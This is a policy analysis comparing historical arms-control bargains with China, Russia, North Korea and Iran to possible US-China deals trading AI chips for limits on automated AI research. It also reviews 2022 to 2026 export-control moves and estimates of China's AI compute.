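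China published the promised export rules on 25 August 2002, 21 months after the pledge and two months before a summit in Texas. The list of controlled items followed the missile regime's list. The United States did not lift the sanctions, and in September 2003 it sanctioned another Chinese company, effectively banning satellite exports for two more years. China applied to join the regime in 2004, but the members had still not accepted it by January 2015. Between 2004 and 2014, the United States sanctioned the Chinese trader Li Fangwei or his companies 14 times over missile sales to Iran.

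Over a decade, Chinese commitments progressed from a vague intention to published regulations. Satellite launch contracts probably contributed, but China also made its concessions around summits, when it wanted better relations generally. Kan reports the sceptics' view that Beijing used missile sales as leverage over American arms sales to Taiwan. If so, complete restraint would have meant giving up a bargaining tool that China valued more than launch contracts.

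### Russia, supercomputers and the test ban

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which Russia and the United States signed on 24 September 1996, prohibits all nuclear explosions. Without tests, weapons laboratories rely on computer simulations to check that ageing warheads still work, and American supercomputers were far faster than Russia's. That December, an official of Russia's atomic energy ministry said Washington had pledged two supercomputers in return for Russia's signature, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russians Cry "Foul" After Ban on Computer Sales*.

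Other Russian accounts were weaker. In Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Seek Compromise Over Disputed Computers*, Russian officials claimed only that American negotiators had hinted in 1995 that the technology would become available. James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, denied in October 1997 that American officials had ever said anything amounting to "a US commitment to provide access to these kind of computers". In his full reply, which appears in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversy Over Russia Supercomputer Purchase* (1997), he said the United States had offered extensive unclassified scientific exchange.

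The best evidence comes from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (1996) dates from six days after the signing, before Washington had refused the machines. It confirms that negotiators had discussed cooperating on the safety and security of each country's warheads. American officials told GAO that the work must be unclassified, must comply with export controls, and must not improve Russian weapons. An official at an American nuclear laboratory added that the projects under discussion did not require computer exports.

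All of this evidence comes from the American side and does not rule out a private hint, but it suggests how an honest misunderstanding could have arisen. In March 1996 Clinton signed a directive on cooperation with Russia over warhead safety and test ban monitoring. A Russian scientist could reasonably have expected such cooperation to include computers, while an American official could have thought the reference to export controls left Washington free to refuse. The record supports an American offer of scientific cooperation, but no document shows a promise of supercomputers.

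#### One computer, several uses

American rules at the time rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), much as today's rules rate chips by TPP. Exporters to Russia needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS for a military buyer and above 7,000 for a civilian one. In its first statement, GAO gave the Convex SPP 2000, the machine Russia most wanted, a maximum rating of about 34,500. The following April, Harold Johnson, the GAO official responsible for that statement, gave a figure of 22,275. He thought it unlikely that Russia's weapons laboratories had acquired any computer rated above about 3,500.

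Russia's atomic energy ministry had said it wanted computers for environmental modelling, such as tracking polluted groundwater. But its minister, Viktor Mikhailov, made approval harder by writing in a letter of 9 September 1996 that the SPP 2000 would help "confirm the reliability" of Russia's nuclear arsenal. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs* reports that the letter also damaged the case for two smaller machines that the ministry still said were for civilian use. In October the White House told the Commerce Department not to approve the sales.

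The rules allowed the government to require access limits, inspections of computer logs, on-site visits or remote monitoring. Even so, Johnson questioned how the United States could detect a switch from civilian to weapons work.

Russia got American computers anyway, and Mikhailov announced in January 1997 that his laboratories had bought them to maintain the arsenal. Some came from IBM through a Moscow reseller and dealers in Germany, and others came from Silicon Graphics, which said the buyers had told it the use was non-military. Johnson noted that Russia could combine the new machines into a system of about 14,000 MTOPS. IBM pleaded guilty in 1998 and agreed to pay $8.67 million, and the two governments later arranged for the IBM computers to move to a civilian centre, as Arms Control Today reported.

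Russia ratified the test ban in 2000 without having officially received any supercomputers, so they were probably not essential to its decision. It revoked the ratification in 2023. Its main stated reason was that the United States had never ratified the treaty.

### The right to peaceful nuclear technology

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a much broader exchange. Every member except five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

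The article specifies no quantities, dates or suppliers. A country that refuses to sell a particular reactor does not clearly break the treaty, and no court can force the sale. The article also does not mention enrichment, which concentrates the type of uranium that both reactors and bombs use. Iran argues that its right to peaceful technology includes enrichment, while American governments have denied that the treaty gives any specific right to enrich.

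India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, read "peaceful" differently from the countries that supplied it. Canada had provided a research reactor, and the United States heavy water for it, on condition that India used them peacefully. In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from the reactor and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on tighter controls, which many developing countries saw as a retreat from Article IV of the treaty.

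A member can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. American nuclear cooperation agreements normally let the United States demand the return of supplied equipment and material if the buyer tests a nuclear weapon. But the United States would struggle to recover a working reactor from an unwilling government, and it could not take back the training it had provided. Statistical studies of civilian nuclear aid disagree about how often such training led towards a weapon.

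The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted for more than half a century, and nearly every country belongs to it. Article IV, which promises cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology, probably deserves only part of the credit. Most members had no serious weapons programme to give up, and some relied on American military protection. A similar clause in an AI treaty, promising China "fair access" to compute, would be easy for the United States to sign but would give China few grounds to expect a particular number of chips.

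### North Korea's frozen reactors

In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its small plutonium-producing reactor, two larger reactors under construction and the plant that could extract plutonium from used fuel. Inspectors would monitor the freeze. North Korea had just removed about 8,000 used fuel rods from the small reactor, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs, and these rods would stay in storage.

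In return, the United States promised to arrange two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. The new reactors would need imported fuel, so North Korea would continue to depend on suppliers. North Korea could not receive the key nuclear components until international inspectors had accounted for its past plutonium production, and it would finish dismantling its old facilities only when the new reactors were complete.

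This schedule gave each side something to withhold at every stage. The United States could stop the oil or the construction, and North Korea could restart its reactor and use the stored rods. Neither had to trust the other with everything at once, which in theory is how instalments protect both sides.

The main drawback was delay. Japan, South Korea and the United States had to set up a consortium, negotiate contracts and agree on who would pay. Congress was reluctant to fund the oil, and shipments often arrived late. Workers broke ground in 1997 but poured the first concrete for the reactor buildings only in August 2002, a few months before the project was due to be finished. Because inspections depended on progress with the reactors, slow construction also delayed when North Korea would have to reveal its past activities.

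North Korea, meanwhile, had been working on another route to a bomb. American officials said that in talks in October 2002 it acknowledged a secret uranium enrichment programme, though it later denied doing so. Kan cites press reports that Pakistan had supplied centrifuges in return for North Korean missiles. The freeze named the plutonium facilities but covered enrichment only indirectly, through a commitment to carry out an earlier agreement with South Korea that banned enrichment.

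The consortium suspended the oil shipments in November. In December North Korea expelled the inspectors and moved to restart its reactor, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Still, the freeze had stopped plutonium production for eight years, and when it ended the suppliers had not delivered the nuclear components for the promised reactors. The Agreed Framework therefore did well at limiting the loss from a failed deal.

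AI developers would find it harder to keep such a freeze for eight years. North Korea's reactor was still roughly as useful in 2002 as in 1994, but chips delivered five years late would be obsolete. A staged chip deal would need to define each instalment by its value at delivery, for example as a share of the best chips then on sale.

### The Iran deal and snapback

The Iran deal of July 2015 had the most detailed terms of these bargains. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for 15 years, far below the roughly 90% that weapons designers prefer, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched material. It also agreed to limit its centrifuges for ten years and accept extensive inspections. In return, the United States, the European Union and the United Nations would lift sanctions related to Iran's nuclear programme.

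Iran had to act before it received sanctions relief. It removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. Inspectors confirmed these steps in January 2016, and the relief began the same day. The United States also agreed to license sales of civilian aircraft, which it had long blocked, and Boeing and Airbus signed contracts for about 180 aircraft.

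President Donald Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Trump objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. The Treasury revoked the aircraft licences after Airbus had delivered three planes and Boeing had delivered none. European governments tried to preserve the deal's benefits, but most large companies left Iran to keep their access to the American market.

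Iran stayed within the main limits for another year, then began to exceed them in mid-2019. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, much closer to weapons grade than anything it held when the deal began.

#### How snapback worked

The deal's snapback provision was meant for a breach by Iran. Any participant could notify the UN Security Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution that kept the UN sanctions lifted. If it did not, the old sanctions returned. Since any permanent member can veto a resolution, Britain, France or the United States could restore the sanctions alone, and Russia and China could not veto their return.

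The Trump administration tried to use snapback in August 2020, but most Council members replied that a country that had left the deal could no longer invoke it. Britain, France and Germany invoked it on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the 15 votes, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. Russia and China called the move legally void and said they would not recognise it, so the restored sanctions lacked the agreement among major powers that had made the earlier ones effective.

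The expiry date also affected the outcome. The Europeans would have lost the power to use snapback on 18 October 2025, so waiting for further talks meant giving it up. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed negotiations and restored inspectors' access, but the two sides did not agree on terms. A chip deal with a fixed end date could push Washington into a similar choice, perhaps when the evidence about automated research is most disputed.

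Some proposals for AI agreements include a snapback clause, which restores restrictions if a party breaks the agreement. The United States hardly needs one for its chip controls, since it can tighten a licensing rule on its own. China would have no comparable way to make the United States resume chip deliveries. Iran was in the same position under the nuclear deal, which gave it only the right to stop meeting its own commitments. For China, the equivalent would be to resume the automated research it had paused.

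### How the bargains compare

| Bargain | What the suppliers gave | Could they take it back? | How clear was the promise? | Who broke it first? | How long did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile deal, 1992 | Lifted bans on satellites, computers and missile technology | Future licences only | Vague | China, on the American account | About 8 months |
| Missile deal, 1994 | Lifted the 1993 sanctions | Future licences, but not advice on rockets | Clear on whole missiles, unclear on parts and factories | Disputed | Perhaps throughout for whole missiles; reports of factory aid from 1995 |
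| Missile deal, 2000 | Waived penalties and agreed to process satellite licences | Yes | Broad, but silent on existing contracts | China, on the American account | Less than 10 months |
| Test ban, 1996 | No supercomputers officially | Nothing to take back | No known written promise | No proven breach | Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked this in 2023 |
| Article IV, 1970 | Access to civilian nuclear technology | Fuel and services, but not knowledge | No quantities; enrichment disputed | Disputed | Still in force, with serious breaches |
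| Agreed Framework, 1994 | Fuel oil and two unfinished reactors | Future oil and components | Clear on plutonium, indirect on enrichment | Disputed: late deliveries and secret enrichment | About 8 years for the plutonium freeze |
| Iran deal, 2015 | Sanctions relief and a few aircraft | Future trade, but not money already received | Very detailed | United States | About 28 months from the start of relief |

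The deals' durations cannot be compared fairly, because the deals asked for different things and inspectors could check some of them much better than others. Still, detailed wording did not make a deal last. The Iran deal defined its limits in percentages and kilograms, and it failed because a new American president no longer wanted it. Precise terms made it easier to show that Iran had been complying, which strengthened Tehran's argument but did not restore the trade. A narrow, well-defined trigger would be just as vulnerable to an American election.

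Countries also responded differently when the benefits were cut off. North Korea restarted its reactor after the oil stopped, and Iran expanded enrichment after the United States restored sanctions. China, by contrast, published its missile export rules while American sanctions were in force. It had an upcoming summit and a large trading relationship with the United States to protect, whereas North Korea and Iran had little American trade to lose. On this evidence, a threat to stop chip deliveries would work best while China still expected other gains from good relations, and worst during a wider break in relations over trade or Taiwan.

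## US and Chinese bargaining over AI chips, 2022 to 2026

The United States has tightened and eased its restrictions on China's access to AI chips several times since October 2022. When it eased them, it sought minerals, money or calmer relations in return, not limits on AI research. Chinese officials have pressed for chips in talks about AI.

### The first controls and the Geneva talks

President Joe Biden's administration did not design the October 2022 export controls to be traded away. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, whereas it had previously aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead. Trading away part of that lead would have meant giving up the new goal.

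Nvidia responded with slower chips for China that fell just under the limits. The Commerce Department changed the limits in October 2023 to cover them, and Nvidia then designed the H20. Chinese companies could see that Washington might soon ban a chip it had allowed, so a promise to supply a particular chip was worth less to them.

Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2023 to start talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks of AI, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Singer also mentions that a chips-for-safety deal was rejected in 2024, but does not say who proposed it or on what terms.

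Each side cared most about a different issue, which in theory makes a trade easier, but American officials had said before the meeting that their technology controls were not negotiable. The Chinese delegation was made up of diplomats, who were poorly placed to work out a technical limit that China's laboratories could accept.

Biden got one commitment on AI from China without offering chips in return. In Lima in November 2024, he and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A few weeks later, his administration widened the chip controls. China retaliated by banning exports of some critical minerals to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). The ban covered gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in goods from chips to military equipment. China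 produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, so Beijing now had something unrelated to AI that it could trade for chips.

### Rare earths and the H20

President Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 made chip policy less predictable. The Biden administration had just issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that also covered the weights of certain AI models. In May, according to Morrison Foerster, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

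In April 2025, the Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Three months later it assured Nvidia that shipments could resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

The trade war probably explains much of the reversal. China had answered Trump's tariffs that April by requiring export licences for several rare earths, metals used in the magnets in electric motors and guided missiles. American carmakers soon ran short. At talks in London in June, China agreed to speed up the licences, and Washington then lifted its recent restrictions on chip design software. In July Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said publicly that the administration had included the H20 in the trade deal along with the magnets.

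If Lutnick was right, this is the clearest case of the United States trading AI chips for a concession from China. Each government relaxed a restriction it had imposed about three months earlier. Both ended up roughly where they had been in March, though each knew more about what the other would give up to have a restriction lifted.

Lobbying may have mattered more than rare earths in Trump's decision to allow H20 sales to China. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, largely convinced Trump and Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips was good for American security. Huang argued that the sales would keep China dependent on the United States and discourage it from developing alternatives. If Trump allowed the sales for that reason, he might have done so even without a concession on rare earths.

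The cycle repeated on a larger scale that autumn. The United States extended its export blacklists to the subsidiaries of listed companies, and China announced much broader controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi then met in South Korea at the end of October and agreed to a truce. The United States suspended the subsidiaries rule, and China paused the new rare earth controls and its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony.

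### A share of the revenue

Trump also asked for money. In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, including the H20. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 there too if the government received 25%. Caputo and Curi describe this charge as a tariff.

The two prices are a poor measure of the security risk. The H200 has nearly seven times the processing performance of the H20 (15,832 ÷ 2,368), but the US government's percentage rose by only two-thirds. The payment came from companies and did not commit the Chinese government to anything, but it did give the US Treasury a reason to want more sales.

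When the Bureau of Industry and Security opened case-by-case licence review in January 2026, it required sellers to show that the chips would have non-military users and that the buyer would screen anyone using them over a network. Sellers also had to list remote users with headquarters in China or several other countries. In principle, the United States could add a condition about automated research to these licences without a treaty. But the condition would bind only the companies that bought chips, and the United States could punish a breach only by refusing them more chips.

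### Licensed chips that did not ship

Washington approved far more chips than China imported. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures on licences for the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 of these chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*). Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000 and Baidu 43,000, although the Pentagon has identified all three as having ties to the Chinese military.

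Few of the H200s licensed for sale to China were shipped. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that none had shipped when Trump visited Beijing in May. In July an American trade official said very few had shipped, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them. Nvidia said in November that it had made "limited shipments" and had since stopped.

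China's policy of technological self-reliance is the most obvious reason for its reluctance to buy American chips. The government wants Chinese companies to buy processors from domestic suppliers such as Huawei, which need sales to fund better designs and factories. In July 2025, soon after Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 to China, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain the chip's alleged security risks. Press reports that year said officials had discouraged companies from buying the H20 and had told state-funded data centres to use domestic chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed the "paucity of orders" for H200s to the same motive, and thought China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

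Chinese companies still wanted American compute and found other ways to get it. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used a data centre run by the British company Nscale (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips through Norway*). ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. By November 2026, the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's newer B300 chips had reached $2.8 million (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7%, as reported in The Straits Times.

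The Chinese government's demand for American chips therefore differs from that of the companies it regulates. The government would have to sign any agreement on AI limits, and it is unlikely to accept a burdensome limit in return for H200s that its own customs officers turn away. It might be holding out for something better, such as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, including the B200 and B300, or chipmaking machines. It might also prefer rented compute to imported chips, because Chinese companies can use rented compute abroad while domestic chipmakers keep the home market.

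### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. AI came up at each meeting, but the talks produced no agreement linking it to chips.

#### Beijing and Washington

In Beijing in May, the two sides discussed shared safety standards for AI but signed no agreement on them. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said afterwards that they had not discussed chip export controls, according to Stan. China had put the controls at the centre of its AI diplomacy in Geneva two years earlier. If Greer's account is right, it no longer did so in May, when it already had licences it was not using.

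At the Washington summit in September, the two governments went further, agreeing to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduling a dialogue on AI for November (Associated Press, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They extended the trade truce by two months, and the White House said China would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028. Nearly a year after the truce, American officials were still asking for rare earth shipments to return to "appropriate levels".

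An incident channel does not require either country to give up any research, so its creation is weak evidence of whether China would accept a tight trigger. One reason to doubt that it would is Stan's report that Beijing had dismissed the AI industry's own proposal for a slowdown as fearmongering.

#### Shenzhen

The third summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on what his administration calls super intelligence, but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said publicly that he opposed strong regulation of the technology.

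Trump's phrase had no definition, so it could cover anything from a telephone line to a cap on automated research. Both leaders could endorse it because it committed them to no specific measure.

Bessent was more specific, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no major military operation should begin without a person's involvement. This extends the idea behind the Lima agreement from nuclear weapons to military action more generally. The United States again gave no chips in return, and had tightened its controls three days earlier.

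George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, thought the two sides might start with farm trade because it was easier than AI or chip controls and could build trust (quoted in Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If so, the summits may be preparing the two sides for harder bargains. But the summits could also be successful because the leaders keep the hardest subjects off the agenda, and a chips-for-safety deal would add two of those subjects at once.

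### The rule of 16 November

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could rent much of the compute that American rules stopped them from importing. The Commerce Department had addressed a related gap on 31 May, when it confirmed that sellers needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent was headquartered in China, even if the company itself was elsewhere. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump's officials disagreed about whether the gap had ever existed. The guidance covered chips that Chinese companies bought abroad, so they could still rent chips from other owners.

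The United States was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out compute to Chinese firms, for possibly diverting restricted chips to China.

#### What it requires

The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use its advanced chips to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A data centre would cross that threshold with 758 of Nvidia's H200s, at 15,832 TPP each, or about 334 of the faster B200s. The 2,000 B200s that ByteDance used in Norway come to about 72 million TPP, six times the threshold.

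The rule counts data centres that share computing tasks together, so suppliers cannot avoid the limit by spreading work over several sites. It also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already provided this much compute must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or they may face export restrictions.

The threshold restricts training more tightly than it restricts automated research. A company that trains a large model needs thousands of chips working closely together, so it would cross the threshold quickly. But copies of a finished model can work separately, so a Chinese developer might rent 700 H200s from each of several unconnected suppliers and run automated researchers on all of them. The researchers' larger experiments would still need bigger clusters.

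A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, whoever the customer is, because American officials see a high risk of diversion to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction. The rule also repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, which were among the few American export rules that applied to AI models themselves.

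The new licensing power could make a future deal easier to enforce. When Chinese companies could mostly rent compute without permission, Washington could not offer it as a concession. Washington can now grant access through licences for data centres and stop renewing them after a breach. No American official has publicly proposed using the rule this way, and its stated purpose is to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls.

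#### A divided administration

The Commerce Department had resisted acting for months. According to Caputo and Curi, whose account rests on six unnamed sources, Trump approved measures against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and on 5 November. Lutnick and another Commerce official delayed them each time. At the November meeting Lutnick warned that the measures would "start a trade war with China", but Bessent and the secretaries of state and defence prevailed. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick.

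The official announcement also suggests that there was a dispute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The bureau would have had little reason to add this if it agreed with the rule. Bessent later played down the split and said that all of Trump's officials were committed to following the president's instructions.

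### China's response

Beijing protested within a day. The foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and said they went against the two countries' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted.

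Beijing's easiest countermeasure would have been to let its pause on the export ban for gallium, germanium and antimony expire as scheduled on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November, it extended the pause to 10 January 2027, when the rest of the trade truce also expires. The same day, a Chinese airline agreed to buy 50 Boeing aircraft. By then Trump had lobbied Nvidia to bring Huang back, and Huang had returned as chief executive.

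The Straits Times gives several explanations for this restraint. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought Huang's return reassured Beijing that Trump believed in technology exports to China, whatever others in Washington wanted. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University argued that China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining the option to escalate, and rejected the idea that it was rewarding Huang's return. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said Beijing was being patient because different American agencies had "different practices". Xi also has domestic reasons to avoid a crisis before a leadership congress in 2027.

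If Wilder is right, Beijing expects the chips to keep coming without a chips-for-safety deal, and would concede little for a formal promise to supply them. Zhao's view suggests that China would resist tying chips to AI limits, because it is trying to stop one dispute from spreading to another. The extension lasted only about six weeks, so Beijing can soon reconsider in either case.

#### China's own export controls

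China is also building export controls it could trade. On 16 October 2026 it proposed to restrict or ban exports of 40 technologies, including 23 that concern AI, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). The proposal would bar companies from exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. Companies might also need permission to export models that have at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters.

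The proposal limits who can receive a model but not its development, so it is not a research trigger. But it shows that Beijing will set a numerical threshold for AI when it thinks doing so serves the national interest. The commerce ministry listed "ensuring that AI remains under human control" among its aims. A cynic would answer that an export threshold protects Chinese companies' advantages, and that they would lose some of those advantages under a research threshold.

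American officials might value a version of these controls. Bessent has complained about cyberattacks that use "dangerous" Chinese models, and a promise to keep the most capable ones from foreign users could reduce that risk. The United States took a similar step in June 2026, when the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful models, though it later lifted the restriction. Trading chips for limits on releasing models would therefore be closer to what both governments already do than trading chips for limits on research.

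### Congress's chip provisions

Congress may soon stop US negotiators from offering China the most valuable chips. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. The package was not yet law on 4 December.

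The central measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. If it becomes law around the new year, a president could not offer those chips to Beijing before mid-2028. By one rough forecast, a leading American developer could be close to fully automating its research before then. The H200 could still be sold to China case by case, though China has mostly declined to import it.

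Another measure under negotiation for the defence bill, the Chip Security Act, could help a future agreement. It would require exported chips to carry, or come with, a mechanism that shows whether someone has diverted them. The version that a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, such as checking a chip's location over a network or auditing the data centre where it should be. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the audits need only be "periodic", which could give a smuggler time to move chips before inspectors arrive, and that the department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Location checks would help enforce a sale limited to particular data centres, but they would not reveal whether the chips there were running automated researchers.

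Beijing has opposed the legislation since at least July, when lawmakers moved to put the three measures into the defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes that move as a new escalation in the technology rivalry. The Nvidia scandal and the Republican defeat in the November 2026 midterm elections strengthened the lawmakers and officials who want tighter controls.

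A president's promise about chips is therefore uncertain. Congress can forbid it, as it did when it capped Soviet credits in 1974, and if Caputo and Curi's sources are right, a cabinet department can delay measures the president has approved. In 2026 the delay favoured chip sales, but a department that opposed sales could hold up licences just as easily. China could respond by demanding chips in advance, which would make the commitment problem worse.

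### Why chips have not bought AI limits

The simplest explanation for the lack of a deal is that nobody has made a serious offer. In 2024 China wanted relief from the controls and the United States wanted to talk about extreme risks, but Washington would not link the two. In 2025 and 2026 Trump was willing to trade chips but asked for other things in return. If so, the failure so far reflects American priorities, and a president who cared more about automated research could still propose the trade.

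The record also fits a less hopeful account, in which China wanted the controls ended on principle and had limited interest in particular chips. Lifting the controls would stop the United States from deciding what Chinese companies may buy. A licence for a second-rank chip, with a 25% charge and a list of remote users, leaves that power in place. This account makes it easier to understand Beijing's response to the H200 and its anger over remote access, which Chinese companies had been using without asking permission.

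Trump's willingness to sell may have weakened the American position too. Beijing had little reason to accept AI limits in exchange for chips when Washington was offering hundreds of thousands of them for a share of the revenue. The remote access rule and the defence bill would make chips scarcer and could raise their value in a negotiation. They might equally convince Xi that he can't rely on American supply, and lead him to invest more in Chinese factories.

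Minerals have been easier to trade for chips because each side can see what it receives. American manufacturers know within weeks whether gallium or magnets have arrived, and Washington can stop issuing licences if they have not. Even if both leaders wanted a deal to limit automated research, neither government could check so quickly whether the other had slowed down. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami in mid-December, less than four weeks before the truce expires, and their unfinished business is mainly tariffs.

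## Estimates of what eased chip controls would change

How much restraint the United States could get in exchange for chips depends on how much compute China would have without them. Neither government publishes a full count of China's compute, so analysts estimate it from customs records, company accounts, court documents and memory factory output.

Estimates usually use H100-equivalents as their unit. One equivalent is the 8-bit processing speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The H200 also counts as one because it is equally fast, although it has better memory. The B200 counts as about 2.3 and the H20 as 0.15. Like total processing performance, the unit doesn't account for memory or software, so it understates the H20's capability.

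### Each country's share

Companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so customs records give a rough picture of where the chips go. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips made there. The gap is growing. Citing the same research, 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average.

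China's share is smaller when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) assigns estimated chip sales to their buyers and finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from Huawei's Chinese competitors.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to include everything:

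| Source of China's compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. A second analyst, working separately, estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models and also arrived at about 2.8 million. Despite this agreement, ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is right to within a factor of ten.

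### What Huawei can make

Huawei is China's largest maker of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei would produce 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, which puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's. Using the ends of the estimate ranges most favourable to Huawei, the share is still only 6%.

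The estimate rests on memory. Most leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI therefore adds up the chips that each source of memory could support:

- 750,000 chips with slower, more plentiful memory
- 430,000 with foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier
- 240,000 with Chinese HBM
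- 80,000 with newly smuggled HBM

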